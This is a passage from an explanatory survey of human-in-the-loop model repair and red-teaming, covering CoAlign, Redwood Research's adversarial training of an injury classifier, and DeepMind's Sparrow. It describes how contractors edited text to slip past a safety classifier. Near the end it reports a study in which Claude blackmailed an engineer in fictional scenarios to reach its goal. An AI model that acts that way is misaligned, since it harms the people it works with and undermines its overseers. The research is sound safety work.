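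Software developers do something similar with regression tests, which they run after every change to check that old features still work. A regression test is usually a fixed input with a known answer. A local model can also label new inputs, so CoAlign can check for broken behaviour on inputs that no earlier test covered. If the local model labels those inputs wrongly, the check can miss failures or report false ones.

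CoAlign protects the model's behaviour on the base data in a similar way. It keeps the original model and treats it as another user, whose concept is the base data. The base data is usually too large to include in every round of fine-tuning, so CoAlign includes only the examples on which the original and current models disagree most.

The number of checks grows quickly because each new concept has to be checked against every earlier one. The twentieth concept needs nineteen checks, which brings the total to at least 190. Many of these may require no labels, but the earlier users have to remain available in case a check involving their concept does.

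A conflict between concepts can also be useful. Khani and Ribeiro imagine a world where bananas are the only yellow things. A model could learn to recognise bananas by colour alone, and the local model might use the same shortcut, so the two would agree. If a second user then teaches the model about corn, the colour rule fails, and the first user has a reason to add examples that distinguish bananas by shape.

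### A worked example

A small regression problem shows how the disagreement arises. Each input is a list of three numbers, and a model predicts the label by multiplying them by three weights and adding the results:

$$\hat y=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3.$$

There are fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. We assume training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent does this for linear models if the weights start at zero.

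The concept covers inputs whose first two numbers are equal. The user supplies one example, $[1,1,0]$, with the label 2. To fit this example, the local model's weights must satisfy $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$, and the minimum-norm weights are $[1,1,0]$. The third weight is zero because the third number was zero in the only example.

The base data also has one example, $[0,1,1]$, with the label 2. The global model has to fit both examples:

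$$\theta_1+\theta_2=2,\qquad \theta_2+\theta_3=2.$$

The minimum-norm solution is always a combination of the examples, so it has the form $a[1,1,0]+b[0,1,1]$. Substituting this into the two equations gives $2a+b=2$ and $a+2b=2$. Therefore $a=b=\tfrac23$, and the weights are $[\tfrac23,\tfrac43,\tfrac23]$.

The global model now fits every example it was trained on, but it has not learned the concept. The input $[0,0,1]$ belongs to the concept, since its first two numbers are equal. The local model predicts 0 for it and the global model predicts $\tfrac23$. With the base example alone, the global model would have had the weights $[0,1,1]$ and predicted 1, so adding the concept's example moved its prediction only part of the way towards the local model's.

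CoAlign shows $[0,0,1]$ to the user, who labels it 0. This adds the equation $\theta_3=0$, which leaves only one solution, $[0,2,0]$. The global and local models now both predict $2a$ for any input in the concept, $[a,a,c]$. Their weights still differ, and they disagree on the base example $[0,1,1]$, where the local model predicts 1. This is harmless because CoAlign uses the local model only inside its concept.

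The user could also have found that the third number does matter. If they had labelled $[0,0,1]$ as 1, that one label would have corrected both models, giving each the weights $[1,1,1]$.

### Limits on the number of corrections

Khani and Ribeiro prove two results about how many such corrections users need to make in this linear setting. Let $S_i^{\mathrm{obv}}$ be the directions that the examples of concept $i$ cover, and let $S_i^{\mathrm{uno}}$ be the directions in which the concept's inputs can vary but its examples so far do not. In the worked example, these are the directions of $[1,1,0]$ and $[0,0,1]$. $S_0^{\mathrm{obv}}$ contains the directions that the base data cover, here that of $[0,1,1]$.

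The first proposition concerns one concept and the base data. It assumes that the unseen directions have no effect on the correct label. The number of disagreements between the local and global models is then at most

$$\dim\Big(\mathrm{proj}_{S_0^{\mathrm{obv}}}\big(S_i^{\mathrm{uno}}\cap(S_i^{\mathrm{uno}}\cap S_0^{\mathrm{obv}})^{\perp}\big)\Big).$$

The calculation of this number starts with the unseen directions and removes those that the base data already covers, since the global model has learned that they have no effect. It then projects the rest onto the base data's directions and counts the dimensions. Directions with no overlap drop out because the minimum-norm solution gives them no weight. In the worked example, one direction remains, and one label was enough.

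The second proposition limits the number of times users have to deal with interference across all $k$ concepts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\dim\Big(\mathrm{proj}_{S_{-i}}\big(S_i^{\mathrm{uno}}\cap(S_i^{\mathrm{uno}}\cap S_{0:k}^{\mathrm{obv}})^{\perp}\big)\Big).$$

Here $S_{0:k}^{\mathrm{obv}}$ contains the directions covered by the base data and all the concepts' examples together, and $S_{-i}$ contains the directions of everything except concept $i$. This includes the unseen directions of the other concepts, because resolving one conflict adds data that may create another. The bound is finite, so in this setting users cannot keep undoing one another's work forever.

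Both results assume a linear model with more features than examples, error-free labels, and minimum-norm training. A text classifier meets none of these conditions exactly, and nobody knows how many directions its concepts share. Khani and Ribeiro call their theory limited and offer it as a first explanation of why interference occurs.

### How often a new concept damaged an old one

To compare CoAlign with AdaTest, Khani and Ribeiro returned to the Quora duplicate-question task. Their RoBERTa-Large model was 92.2% accurate overall, but between 0% and 61% accurate on six concepts from CheckList. AdaTest users had already repaired all six.

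CoAlign quickly found the further kinds of failure mentioned earlier, though it had the advantage over AdaTest of starting from AdaTest's labels. For example, the repaired model treated becoming "a mysterious person" and becoming "someone with no mystery" as duplicates. It also failed to recognise that becoming "a blind person" means the same as becoming someone who has lost their vision.

The next experiment measured interference between pairs of concepts. In the pair that seemed likely to conflict, the original concept was that "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative" mean the same, which requires a model to learn that different wording can leave a question unchanged. The new concept was that a modifier can change a question, as in "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?". The other pair's concepts were similar, with one about synonyms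 and one about phrases such as "less X" and "more [opposite of X]".

For each method, Khani and Ribeiro trained one model on the original concept's data and another on the data for both concepts. They generated new examples of the original concept and labelled 50 that the two models disagreed on. A case was "broken" if adding the new concept changed a right answer to a wrong one, and "fixed" if it did the reverse.

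| Cases out of 50 | CoAlign data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting concepts: broken | 7 | 24 |
| Conflicting concepts: fixed | 5 | 2 |
| Similar concepts: broken | 9 | 18 |
| Similar concepts: fixed | 20 | 18 |

CoAlign data did much less damage in both pairs, and with similar concepts it fixed more than twice as many cases as it broke. With conflicting concepts, it still broke slightly more cases than it fixed.

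The numbers in each column do not add up to 50 because Khani and Ribeiro set aside examples that were invalid, outside the concept or unclear. The task has only two labels, so when two models disagree on a clear example, one must be right. This means they set aside 38 of CoAlign's 50 cases in the conflicting pair and 24 of AdaTest's. Of the clear cases, the new concept broke 7 of 12 with CoAlign and 24 of 26 with AdaTest. CoAlign still did better, but 12 cases are very few.

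All 50 cases were also ones where the models disagreed, so the table doesn't show how often they disagree. If the CoAlign models disagreed on 1% of inputs and the AdaTest models on 10%, CoAlign's advantage would be much larger than it looks, but it could also be smaller. Khani and Ribeiro also don't report how many labels each method used, so extra labels could account for some of the difference.

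### Starting from misleading examples

A user's first examples may be badly unrepresentative. To test this, Khani and Ribeiro used Amazon reviews containing "battery life" or "my skin". In the biased version, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative, so a classifier could label them all correctly by looking for the word "skin".

CoAlign started with ten biased examples and added ten more in each of five rounds. A larger model, trained on a large set of Amazon reviews and 98.6% accurate, supplied the labels in place of a user. For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on the same number of examples drawn at random from the biased data.

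| Accuracy (%) | Biased reviews | All battery and skin reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the concept | 86.7 | 82.6 |
| Plain data collection | 98.6 | 80.7 |
| CoAlign | 94.9 | 94.5 |

Plain data collection produced a classifier that did very well on the biased reviews but slightly worse than before on the full set. CoAlign avoided this because its local and global models disagreed about positive reviews of skin products, which led GPT-3 to write the kind of example that was missing. The local model had seen only the biased examples, while the global model had started with reviews about installing products and had not learned to treat "my skin" as negative.

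The comparison puts plain data collection at a disadvantage because it could never have found a positive skin review in the biased data, while CoAlign could get one from GPT-3. Khani and Ribeiro did not test GPT-3 without the disagreement score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the score and how much from having a generator at all. A real user would also label more slowly than the stand-in model, and probably less consistently.

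### A small gain over ordinary active learning

In another experiment, Khani and Ribeiro removed the generator and tested only the rule for choosing examples. Three methods picked batches of 50 from the same pool of unlabelled examples. One chose at random, one chose the examples the model was least certain about, and one chose those on which the local and global models disagreed most.

The researchers began with a model trained on MNLI, a large data set for natural language inference. The model was 93.5% accurate on ordinary examples but only 23.5% accurate on inferences like the one from a claim about all cats to one about small cats. They then taught it this concept together with the reverse one, in which "Some cats like tuna" follows from "Some small cats like tuna". In a separate test, they took a sentiment classifier for e-book reviews and taught it to handle reviews of four other kinds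 of product.

| Accuracy (%), mean of ten runs | Random | Uncertainty | CoAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: average over concepts | 89.6 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| MNLI: worst concept | 87.7 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| Amazon: average over concepts | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| Amazon: worst concept | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.0 |

CoAlign was ahead in every row, but it beat uncertainty sampling, a standard rule in active learning, by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Uncertainty sampling therefore achieved most of the gain over random choice on MNLI without any local models. This weakens the case for using local models just to save labels. They may still be useful for steering a generator and checking old concepts, which this experiment did not test.

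### Measuring interference before anyone labels

CoAlign users have to know which concept they want to teach. *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) instead searches for weak spots automatically. It groups a model's validation examples into clusters, looks for clusters with many errors, and estimates what would happen if people added more data of each kind.

The estimate uses two measures. Let $M$ be the current model and $M'$ the model after extra training on a cluster $c$. Generalisation and interference are

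$$GC(c)=\mathrm{Acc}(M',c_{\mathrm{val}})-\mathrm{Acc}(M,c_{\mathrm{val}}),$$

$$IC(c)=\mathrm{Acc}(M,D_{\mathrm{val}})-\mathrm{Acc}(M',D_{\mathrm{val}}),$$

where $c_{\mathrm{val}}$ is a held-out part of the cluster and $D_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the general validation data. A cluster is worth working on if the first number is high and the second is close to zero or negative.

One clustering method grouped only examples with the same label. On film reviews, this gave an average generalisation of 0.13 but an interference of 0.19, probably because the model had just become more likely to predict each cluster's label everywhere. AdaTest's first immigration repair failed in much the same way.

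On the Quora questions, every way of clustering led to high interference. He et al. traced this to inconsistent labels in the original data. For example, "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were labelled as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" were labelled as different. CoAlign's main interference test used models trained on the same data, so inconsistent labels may have caused some of the interference there too.

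He and colleagues then had 12 people label GPT-3's suggestions, two for film reviews and ten for MNLI. Each person worked on one cluster for up to 90 minutes. As in CoAlign, a local model for each cluster guided the search. When each cluster had its own repaired model, average accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.6% on the film-review clusters and from 60.6% to 65.0% on the MNLI clusters.

Training one model on everyone's labels gave nearly the same averages, 83.0% and 64.9%, and slightly raised overall accuracy on both tasks. But the MNLI average hid some interference. One cluster rose from 55.6% to 66.7% with its own labels, then fell back to 55.6% when the researchers added everyone else's. Another improved only with the combined labels. The MNLI clusters averaged only 88 examples, so results for single clusters are uncertain. He and colleagues also had to include two original examples for every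 new one to limit the interference. They pooled the labels without CoAlign's check on earlier concepts, and the interference they found suggests why such a check could be useful.

### Four users and the cases they could not label

The pilot study of CoAlign had four participants: one computer scientist and three people with no background in AI. Each chose a concept for a sentiment or toxicity classifier and worked through five to seven rounds. All four said the model came closer to what they wanted.

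The classifier got every starting example right for the user working on Islam and sentiment, so it would have seemed fine without a search. The first round revealed the errors described above, and later rounds produced harder sentences, such as "Lara, president of ISIS, said ...". A user working on gender and toxicity reached the sentence "Men have caused most of the wars".

Eventually, all four users reached sentences they could not label. Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the models had learned the clear cases of each concept and only borderline ones remained. This is plausible, but they did not measure accuracy on a separate set of examples. A user can also be unable to label a sentence because none of the available labels fits it. For example, a statement that quotes the president of ISIS might express no sentiment itself but be about something very negative.

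### When users disagree

Interference is a fault in the model, and more data can correct it. A different problem arises if two users want different labels for the same sentence, which CoAlign assumes never happens. The check on earlier concepts would probably reveal the conflict, but the system has no way to settle it. The first user could restore the old label, and the second could object at the next check. The proof that the corrections must end would not apply, because it assumes that there is one correct answer. Khani and Ribeiro suggest discussion, voting or a model that reflects several views, but they did not build any of these.

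CoAlign also has no protection against a malicious user, who could teach the model a harmful concept. The check on earlier concepts would then protect that concept from later users' changes, as it does the others.

All the experiments used classifiers. Khani and Ribeiro suggest that a user could extend the method to text generation by marking whether each output fits their concept. A local classifier would learn from these marks, and the developer would train the global model with a separate reward model for each concept instead of a single one. They leave this for future work.

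### Disagreement in generated text

Two classifiers disagree if they choose different labels, but two chatbots almost never write the same reply. A search for disagreement between chatbots therefore needs a way to tell which differences matter. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) scored each reply by how strongly it favoured particular values.

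They generated over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's IT costs. Twelve models replied to each request, and another model scored every reply on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement on that request.

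Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. Three models judged the replies by majority vote, including o3, which was also one of the five being tested. All five failed on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of requests chosen at random. In such cases, the researchers found rules that contradicted one another or could be read in several ways. Correcting the replies one by one would not fix the rules, because someone has to decide what they should require.

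In another 17.9% of the strong disagreements, all five replies passed. When classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, but chatbots can give very different replies that are all acceptable under the rules. The judges were also unreliable, with each pair agreeing only about 70% of the time. The study therefore supports using disagreement to find requests worth reading, but a person would still have to judge the replies.

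*Policy Maps* (2024) describes *Policy Projector*, a tool for doing this kind of work by hand. Designers use it to explore a map of a model's outputs, group the outputs into concepts, and write if-then rules for how the model should behave.

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) is closer to CoAlign. It lets members of an online community on the chat platform Discord design a chatbot together. Members write the bot's tasks in plain English, stating when the bot should respond and what it should do. A language model checks the tasks for wording that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. It then writes messages that might expose the problem, and members see how the bot would reply and vote on whether each reply is good.

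After every edit, Botender runs the saved cases again, so members can see whether the change has spoiled a reply they liked. By default, an edit needs three votes in favour to go live. Voting lets the community settle disagreements, although a majority can overrule members who object.

Kuo and colleagues tested Botender for five days with 31 people from six Discord communities. The participants put 69 tasks into use and saved 800 test cases, 95% of which Botender had generated. On average, they rated the cases 5.45 out of 7 for helping to reveal differences of opinion. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings. No more than six people took part from any community, even one with 429 members, so the votes represented only a small part of the larger groups.

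Botender changes the bot's instructions and does not train the model. Some participants expected their votes to teach the bot directly, but found they had to rewrite the instructions themselves. Others wanted Botender to warn them when two tasks conflicted, which it could not do.

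## Redwood Research's injury classifier: searching for failures that are already rare

AdaTest users found failures quickly because the models they tested still failed often. Searching gets much slower once failures are rare, and for some uses even rare failures are unacceptable. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tried to remove the remaining failures from a model that was already very reliable. Daniel Ziegler had also led the 2019 study of human preferences described earlier.

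### A task in which one failure counts as a disaster

The researchers were thinking of future AI systems whose worst mistakes could not be undone. Average performance is a poor measure of such a system, because a single failure could outweigh everything it did well. They also assumed that people could recognise a disastrous output but could not check every output. A developer might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions once the system was in use.

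The researchers chose a harmless task with the same structure. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scores each proposed sentence on how likely it is to contain an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the first model tries again, up to 100 times. They trained only the classifier, so a failure is a sentence that contains an injury but that the classifier lets through.

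Most people can recognise an injury in a story, but no simple program can, so people had to supply the labels. The researchers defined an injury as new harm to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, as did an injury that the text only implied, if that was the most natural reading. More than 100 people labelled passages, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels.

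### The search

The researchers first trained a baseline classifier with 304 million parameters, small even for 2022, on 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of them injurious. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, which means training a model on failures that someone has deliberately searched for.

In the first round, contractors wrote passages from scratch and watched the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit a passage if its score was below 5% and they thought it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the passages from the first round. The researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and people labelled them. This was an easy way to get 12,514 more examples, but only 21% of them contained an injury.

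For the third round, contractors started with a passage that already contained an injury and edited it until the classifier accepted it. Software highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested plausible replacements. The contractors had to judge whether the edited passage still described an injury. They produced 4,904 training examples, and people labelled 62% of them injurious. The examples labelled harmless were also useful, since they helped the classifier learn the boundary between injurious and harmless text.

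The researchers trained a new classifier after each round, always on 166,210 passages. They removed one ordinary passage for every new one they added, so later classifiers were trained on better examples but not more of them.

They also tried to automate the search by training a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed, an approach similar to CoAlign's. But many of the passages were harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and they tended to resemble one another.

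### A strict threshold did most of the work

A classifier can avoid every failure by rejecting everything, so the researchers also measured how good the remaining stories were. Raters compared continuations from the filtered and unfiltered systems, with a tie counting as half a win. The researchers then chose the strictest threshold at which they were reasonably confident that the filtered system would win at least 48% of comparisons.

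The final classifier rejected any sentence that it scored above a threshold of 0.18%. This excluded about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet the filtered stories still won 49.4% of comparisons. Quality suffered so little because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that such a strict filter would probably do more harm on a task with fewer acceptable answers.

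Estimating how often injuries still got through took some care. If a prompt comes from a battle scene, the classifier may accept only one continuation in twenty. The system will then try about twenty times, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. A test set with one continuation per prompt under-represents these difficult prompts among the accepted passages. The researchers corrected for this with the kind of inverse weighting described earlier:

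$$\hat F=\frac{\sum w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum w(x)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{\hat p_{\mathrm{accept}}(x)}.$$

The sums cover the test passages that the classifier accepted. For a prompt $x$ and continuation $y$, $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the continuation is injurious and 0 if not, and $\hat p_{\mathrm{accept}}(x)$ is the share of 100 sampled continuations that the classifier accepts. The battle scene would have a weight of 20.

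About 2.4% of the unfiltered continuations contained an injury. The baseline classifier reduced this to an estimated 0.003%, roughly 800 times lower, before any adversarial training. Most of the reliability on ordinary inputs therefore came from the strict threshold.

### Why the researchers measured time

The researchers labelled 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. Each classifier missed only two or three of the injurious passages, too few to show which classifier was best. The researchers therefore recorded how long contractors took to find a new failure, a measure that could still change when ordinary failures had almost disappeared.

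Ziegler described two ways a system that behaved well in training could later do harm. It could fail at random but so rarely that nobody noticed, which a very large random sample might reveal. It could also fail only in some unusual situation, which random sampling might never produce. The measure also covers this second kind of failure, because contractors searched deliberately for such situations and could write sentences that the story generator was unlikely to produce.

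To keep the comparison fair, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without telling them which it was. Other contractors checked the submissions. The researchers then divided the total working time by the number of successful finds.

Redwood Research estimated in its announcement that finding one failure of the baseline by labelling random passages would take about 30,000 labels and cost $10,000. A contractor with the editing software found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. Contractors without the software needed 20 minutes, so most of the saving came from searching deliberately.

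Time per failure depends heavily on who is searching. If contractors run out of ideas, the time rises even if someone with a different idea could still break the classifier quickly. The measure also counts ten uses of one trick as ten failures, and it gives a barely implied bruise the same weight as a death. Like any measure based on a deliberate search, it does not show how often failures will occur in use.

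### Twice as hard to break

| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure, with software | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per failure, without software | 20 | 44 |
| Injurious passages missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated injuries in filtered output | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Comparisons won against unfiltered output | 49.3% | 49.4% |

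Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure with the software and slightly more than doubled it without. The second result is less certain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.5 times. Ziegler and colleagues also found that the final classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled the earlier ones. Most passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so most of its failures were old ones that training had not fixed, whereas AdaTest's first repairs often created new failures.

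Ordinary performance neither worsened noticeably nor clearly improved. The estimated rates of 0.0030% and 0.0022% are each based on two missed passages, and both 95% intervals start at zero. The test stories may also have been too similar to one another, because the generator had learned from only the first part of an alphabetical archive, where stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were over-represented.

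Whether doubling the time needed to find a failure was a success depends on the goal. A contractor with the software could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37. One reader of the announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and pointed out that the first doubling is probably the easiest. Ziegler agreed that there was a long way to go, and thought the team had made more progress on finding failures than on preventing them.

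### The drift to borderline cases

As the classifier improved, the failures that contractors found became milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten passages that had fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier each passage had fooled, and gave lower scores to those that had fooled the later ones. The worst passage in the baseline's sample revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in the final classifier's sample only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

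The contractors' instructions explain at least part of this drift better than the possibility that training had removed the blatant failures. The contractors had to lower the score while keeping the passage injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury less obvious. They were not rewarded for finding a worse one. Some blatant failures also remained, since a researcher using the same software got the final classifier to accept an unambiguous death after about an hour of trying.

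Because of a misunderstanding with the supplier, labellers of the test passages could not choose "Unsure", so they had to label doubtful cases injurious or harmless. Two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary test passages and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. With a stricter definition, contractors would probably have needed even longer to break the final classifier, so the doubling of that time may understate how much harder it became for them to find clear failures. A more skilled searcher might not have had the same difficulty.

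The misses on ordinary passages were mostly debatable. The four classifiers missed four different passages between them. The researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious, and the final classifier caught it.

### What the researchers took back

Redwood Research presented the results as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of an AI system deceiving its developers. The measurements stood, but it later added a note that the tone had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

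In a second note, they said they no longer fully endorsed some of their more theoretical claims. One was that training a model to search for failures was unlikely to work, because a searcher built from the same base model as the classifier would have roughly the same information. Ziegler told Filan that this had been "a little bit overstated". People label what the searcher finds, which adds information that neither model had, so the searcher can be useful even if many of its finds are false alarms.

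Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He thought the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and other kinds of attack would probably still work. He also regretted using such a broad definition of injury for the final test. It left the classifier no margin for error, since any mistake about an ambiguous sentence counted as a failure. The researchers could instead have trained the classifier to reject anything doubtful and counted only clear injuries as failures when they tested it.

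A later check showed that the classifier had learned little from the edited passages. It scored more than 99% of a held-out set of them below 50%, even though most described an injury. It could still reject many of them, because it rejected anything that scored above 0.18%. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' edits, which would not help it detect an injury described in ordinary prose.

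Redwood Research had also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the editing software, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. More frequent retraining, as in AdaTest's loop, might have forced them to find new ones.

### Whether the training covers failures nobody found

Ziegler argued, in reply to the reader who found the doubling disappointing, that a larger model might have learned more from the same examples. Later work supports this. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters against automated attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to become harder to fool, and were often better at resisting a kind of attack that had not been part of their training. But if the attacker and the developer both doubled their computing power, the attacker still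 gained at every size studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so very large models might eventually reverse it.

Having many examples does not make up for a lack of variety. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that a trained model can still fail when someone merely rewords or translates a request because a fixed set of found failures covers too little of natural language. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with an automated search. Most of the failures the search found followed just two patterns, and training on them reduced failures of the kinds in the training data but not failures under other attack strategies.

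The content of the corrections also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional test scenarios in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, could reach its assigned goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

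But training on similar scenarios did not reduce bad behaviour on a separate set of automated audits. A different data set worked better. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the assistant itself had no incentive to do anything wrong. Training on it produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the replies was again crucial, and the failure rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles.

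Language models wrote and checked the examples, so this differs from failure labelling as AdaTest's users practised it. Still, it suggests that a correction can generalise further if it includes the reason for the right answer, which a label of "injurious" or "harmless" leaves out. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's rules. For a broader problem, they warn that direct training can hide the failure by fixing only the cases the developer knows how to test.

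Choosing new failures to test a repair on is difficult because one kind of bad behaviour can have several causes, and a repair for one cause may not work for another. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) therefore uses held-out tests with the same cause as the training examples but a different setting.

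## Sparrow: rule-by-rule labels in the training of a chatbot

Redwood Research's labellers applied a single rule, and the system could discard a bad sentence and try again. A chatbot must follow many rules and also be useful. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's sister company, trained a chatbot called Sparrow to do both. The researchers collected failure labels for one rule at a time, as well as comparisons of whole replies, and used both in the same reinforcement learning run.

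### Two jobs for the participants

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At first the researchers gave it only a prompt, which described a respectful and polite assistant and included a sample conversation. The chatbot could search Google and show the user a passage from the results beside its reply.

The researchers wrote 23 short rules. They drew on earlier studies of harmful language and consulted experts, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). Some rules forbid threats, insults and stereotypes. Others forbid the chatbot from pretending to be a person or giving certain harmful advice, and a few concern ordinary quality, such as staying on topic.

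To collect failure labels, the researchers gave each participant one rule and asked them to talk the chatbot into breaking it. The participant then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Failed attempts were still useful because they showed the chatbot getting a difficult case right. AdaTest++ users often neglected to save such cases.

For the comparisons, participants saw several replies to the same message and chose the best. Some replies came with search evidence and some did not, so the choices also recorded when people wanted a claim backed up.

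*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI paper, reports that people annotated more than 14,000 conversations for Sparrow. DeepMind kept adding to the data by having participants talk to newer versions of the chatbot, so people kept looking for failures as the model changed.

### Combining the rules with the preferences

The researchers trained a rule reward model on the failure labels. It takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input, and estimates whether the chatbot broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can cover all 23 rules. If each rule had a separate classifier, even 14,000 conversations spread evenly would leave only about 600 for each. A shared model can also use what it learns about insults when it scores a conversation for threats.

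Separate preference reward models learned from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of score. Leaving out how the researchers scaled the terms, the reward for a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ has the form

$$R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{pref}}(x,y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_{\mathrm{rule}}(x,y,i),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the preference score, $n$ is the number of rules, and $R_{\mathrm{rule}}(x,y,i)$ is high if the reply seems to follow rule $i$.

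The scaling of the rule and preference scores matters a great deal. Suppose each rule score runs from 0 to 1, and a reply plainly breaks one of 23 rules and follows the rest. The average falls from 1 to 22/23, a loss of about 0.04. If preference scores typically differed by a whole point between replies, the chatbot would score higher by breaking a rule whenever people liked the result slightly better. An average also treats all rules alike, so a threat lowers it no more than an unnecessary repetition does.

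The conversations used in this stage came from a public collection of questions called ELI5, dialogues that earlier versions of Sparrow had generated, and participants' conversations with those versions. The participants' attempts to make Sparrow break the rules could therefore be used both as labelled examples for the rule reward model and as conversations for Sparrow to reply to during training.

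### How often people could still break the rules

After training, Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of the conversations in which participants tried to make it break them. DeepMind reports that the original dialogue model did so roughly three times as often. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary in the newsletter *The Batch*, gives the original model's rate as 20%, or two and a half times Sparrow's.

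Participants also preferred Sparrow's replies to the baselines' more often than not. When they asked factual questions, they judged its replies plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the baseline. These results matter because making the chatbot evasive would have been the easiest way to lower the violation rate.

About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, and the participants were not specialists in attacking chatbots. Like Redwood Research's time per failure, the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. It also does not show how much of the improvement over the original model came from the rule labels, because the two models differed in several ways. Sparrow had also trained on the preference comparisons, and people may well have preferred replies that happened to follow the rules.

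### Whether it helps to name the rule

Glaese and colleagues asked participants to make the chatbot break specific rules, rather than to make it do something harmful in any way they chose. They compared general and specific rules, and concluded that specific ones produced more targeted judgements and made the rule reward model more efficient.

One of two plausible reasons is that people given a specific rule to break look for failures they would otherwise miss. Many people who are asked only to make a chatbot misbehave will try to provoke insults or get instructions for a crime, but few will ask about a rash, because medical advice does not look like misbehaviour. If the developer has few labels for a rule, it can assign that rule to more people.

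The other reason is that a specific question is easier to answer consistently. Mu and colleagues give an example from their work at OpenAI, in which people ranked replies to messages about self-harm. Some of them favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The instructions did not cover this, so they used their own judgement, and a model trained on the rankings could have learned to give everyone the US number.

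A list of rules also limits the search, because nobody will be assigned to look for a failure that no rule describes. An interviewee in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot* raised the related problem that a rule can be right in most cases and still miss rare and sensitive ones. An AdaTest user, by contrast, can accept an unexpected suggestion and start a new topic for it. Sparrow's comparisons provide a partial safeguard, because a participant can reject a bad reply without citing a rule.

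### What the rule labels could not settle

Even with a specific rule, raters disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken it. Under a rule against medical advice, for example, if a user mentions a headache and the chatbot suggests a glass of water, one rater may call the reply medical advice and another common sense. A reward model trained on both labels will give the reply a middling score, which neither encourages nor discourages such suggestions. The disagreement also makes the 8% figure less exact than it looks, since stricter raters would have reported a higher rate from the same conversations.

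Even if every rater agreed, their labels would miss some biases. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but raters applied it to one conversation at a time, and some biases are only visible across many replies. If a chatbot wrote 100 stories about a nurse and made the nurse a woman in 98 of them, it would be biased, but each story would pass because making one nurse a woman breaks no rule.

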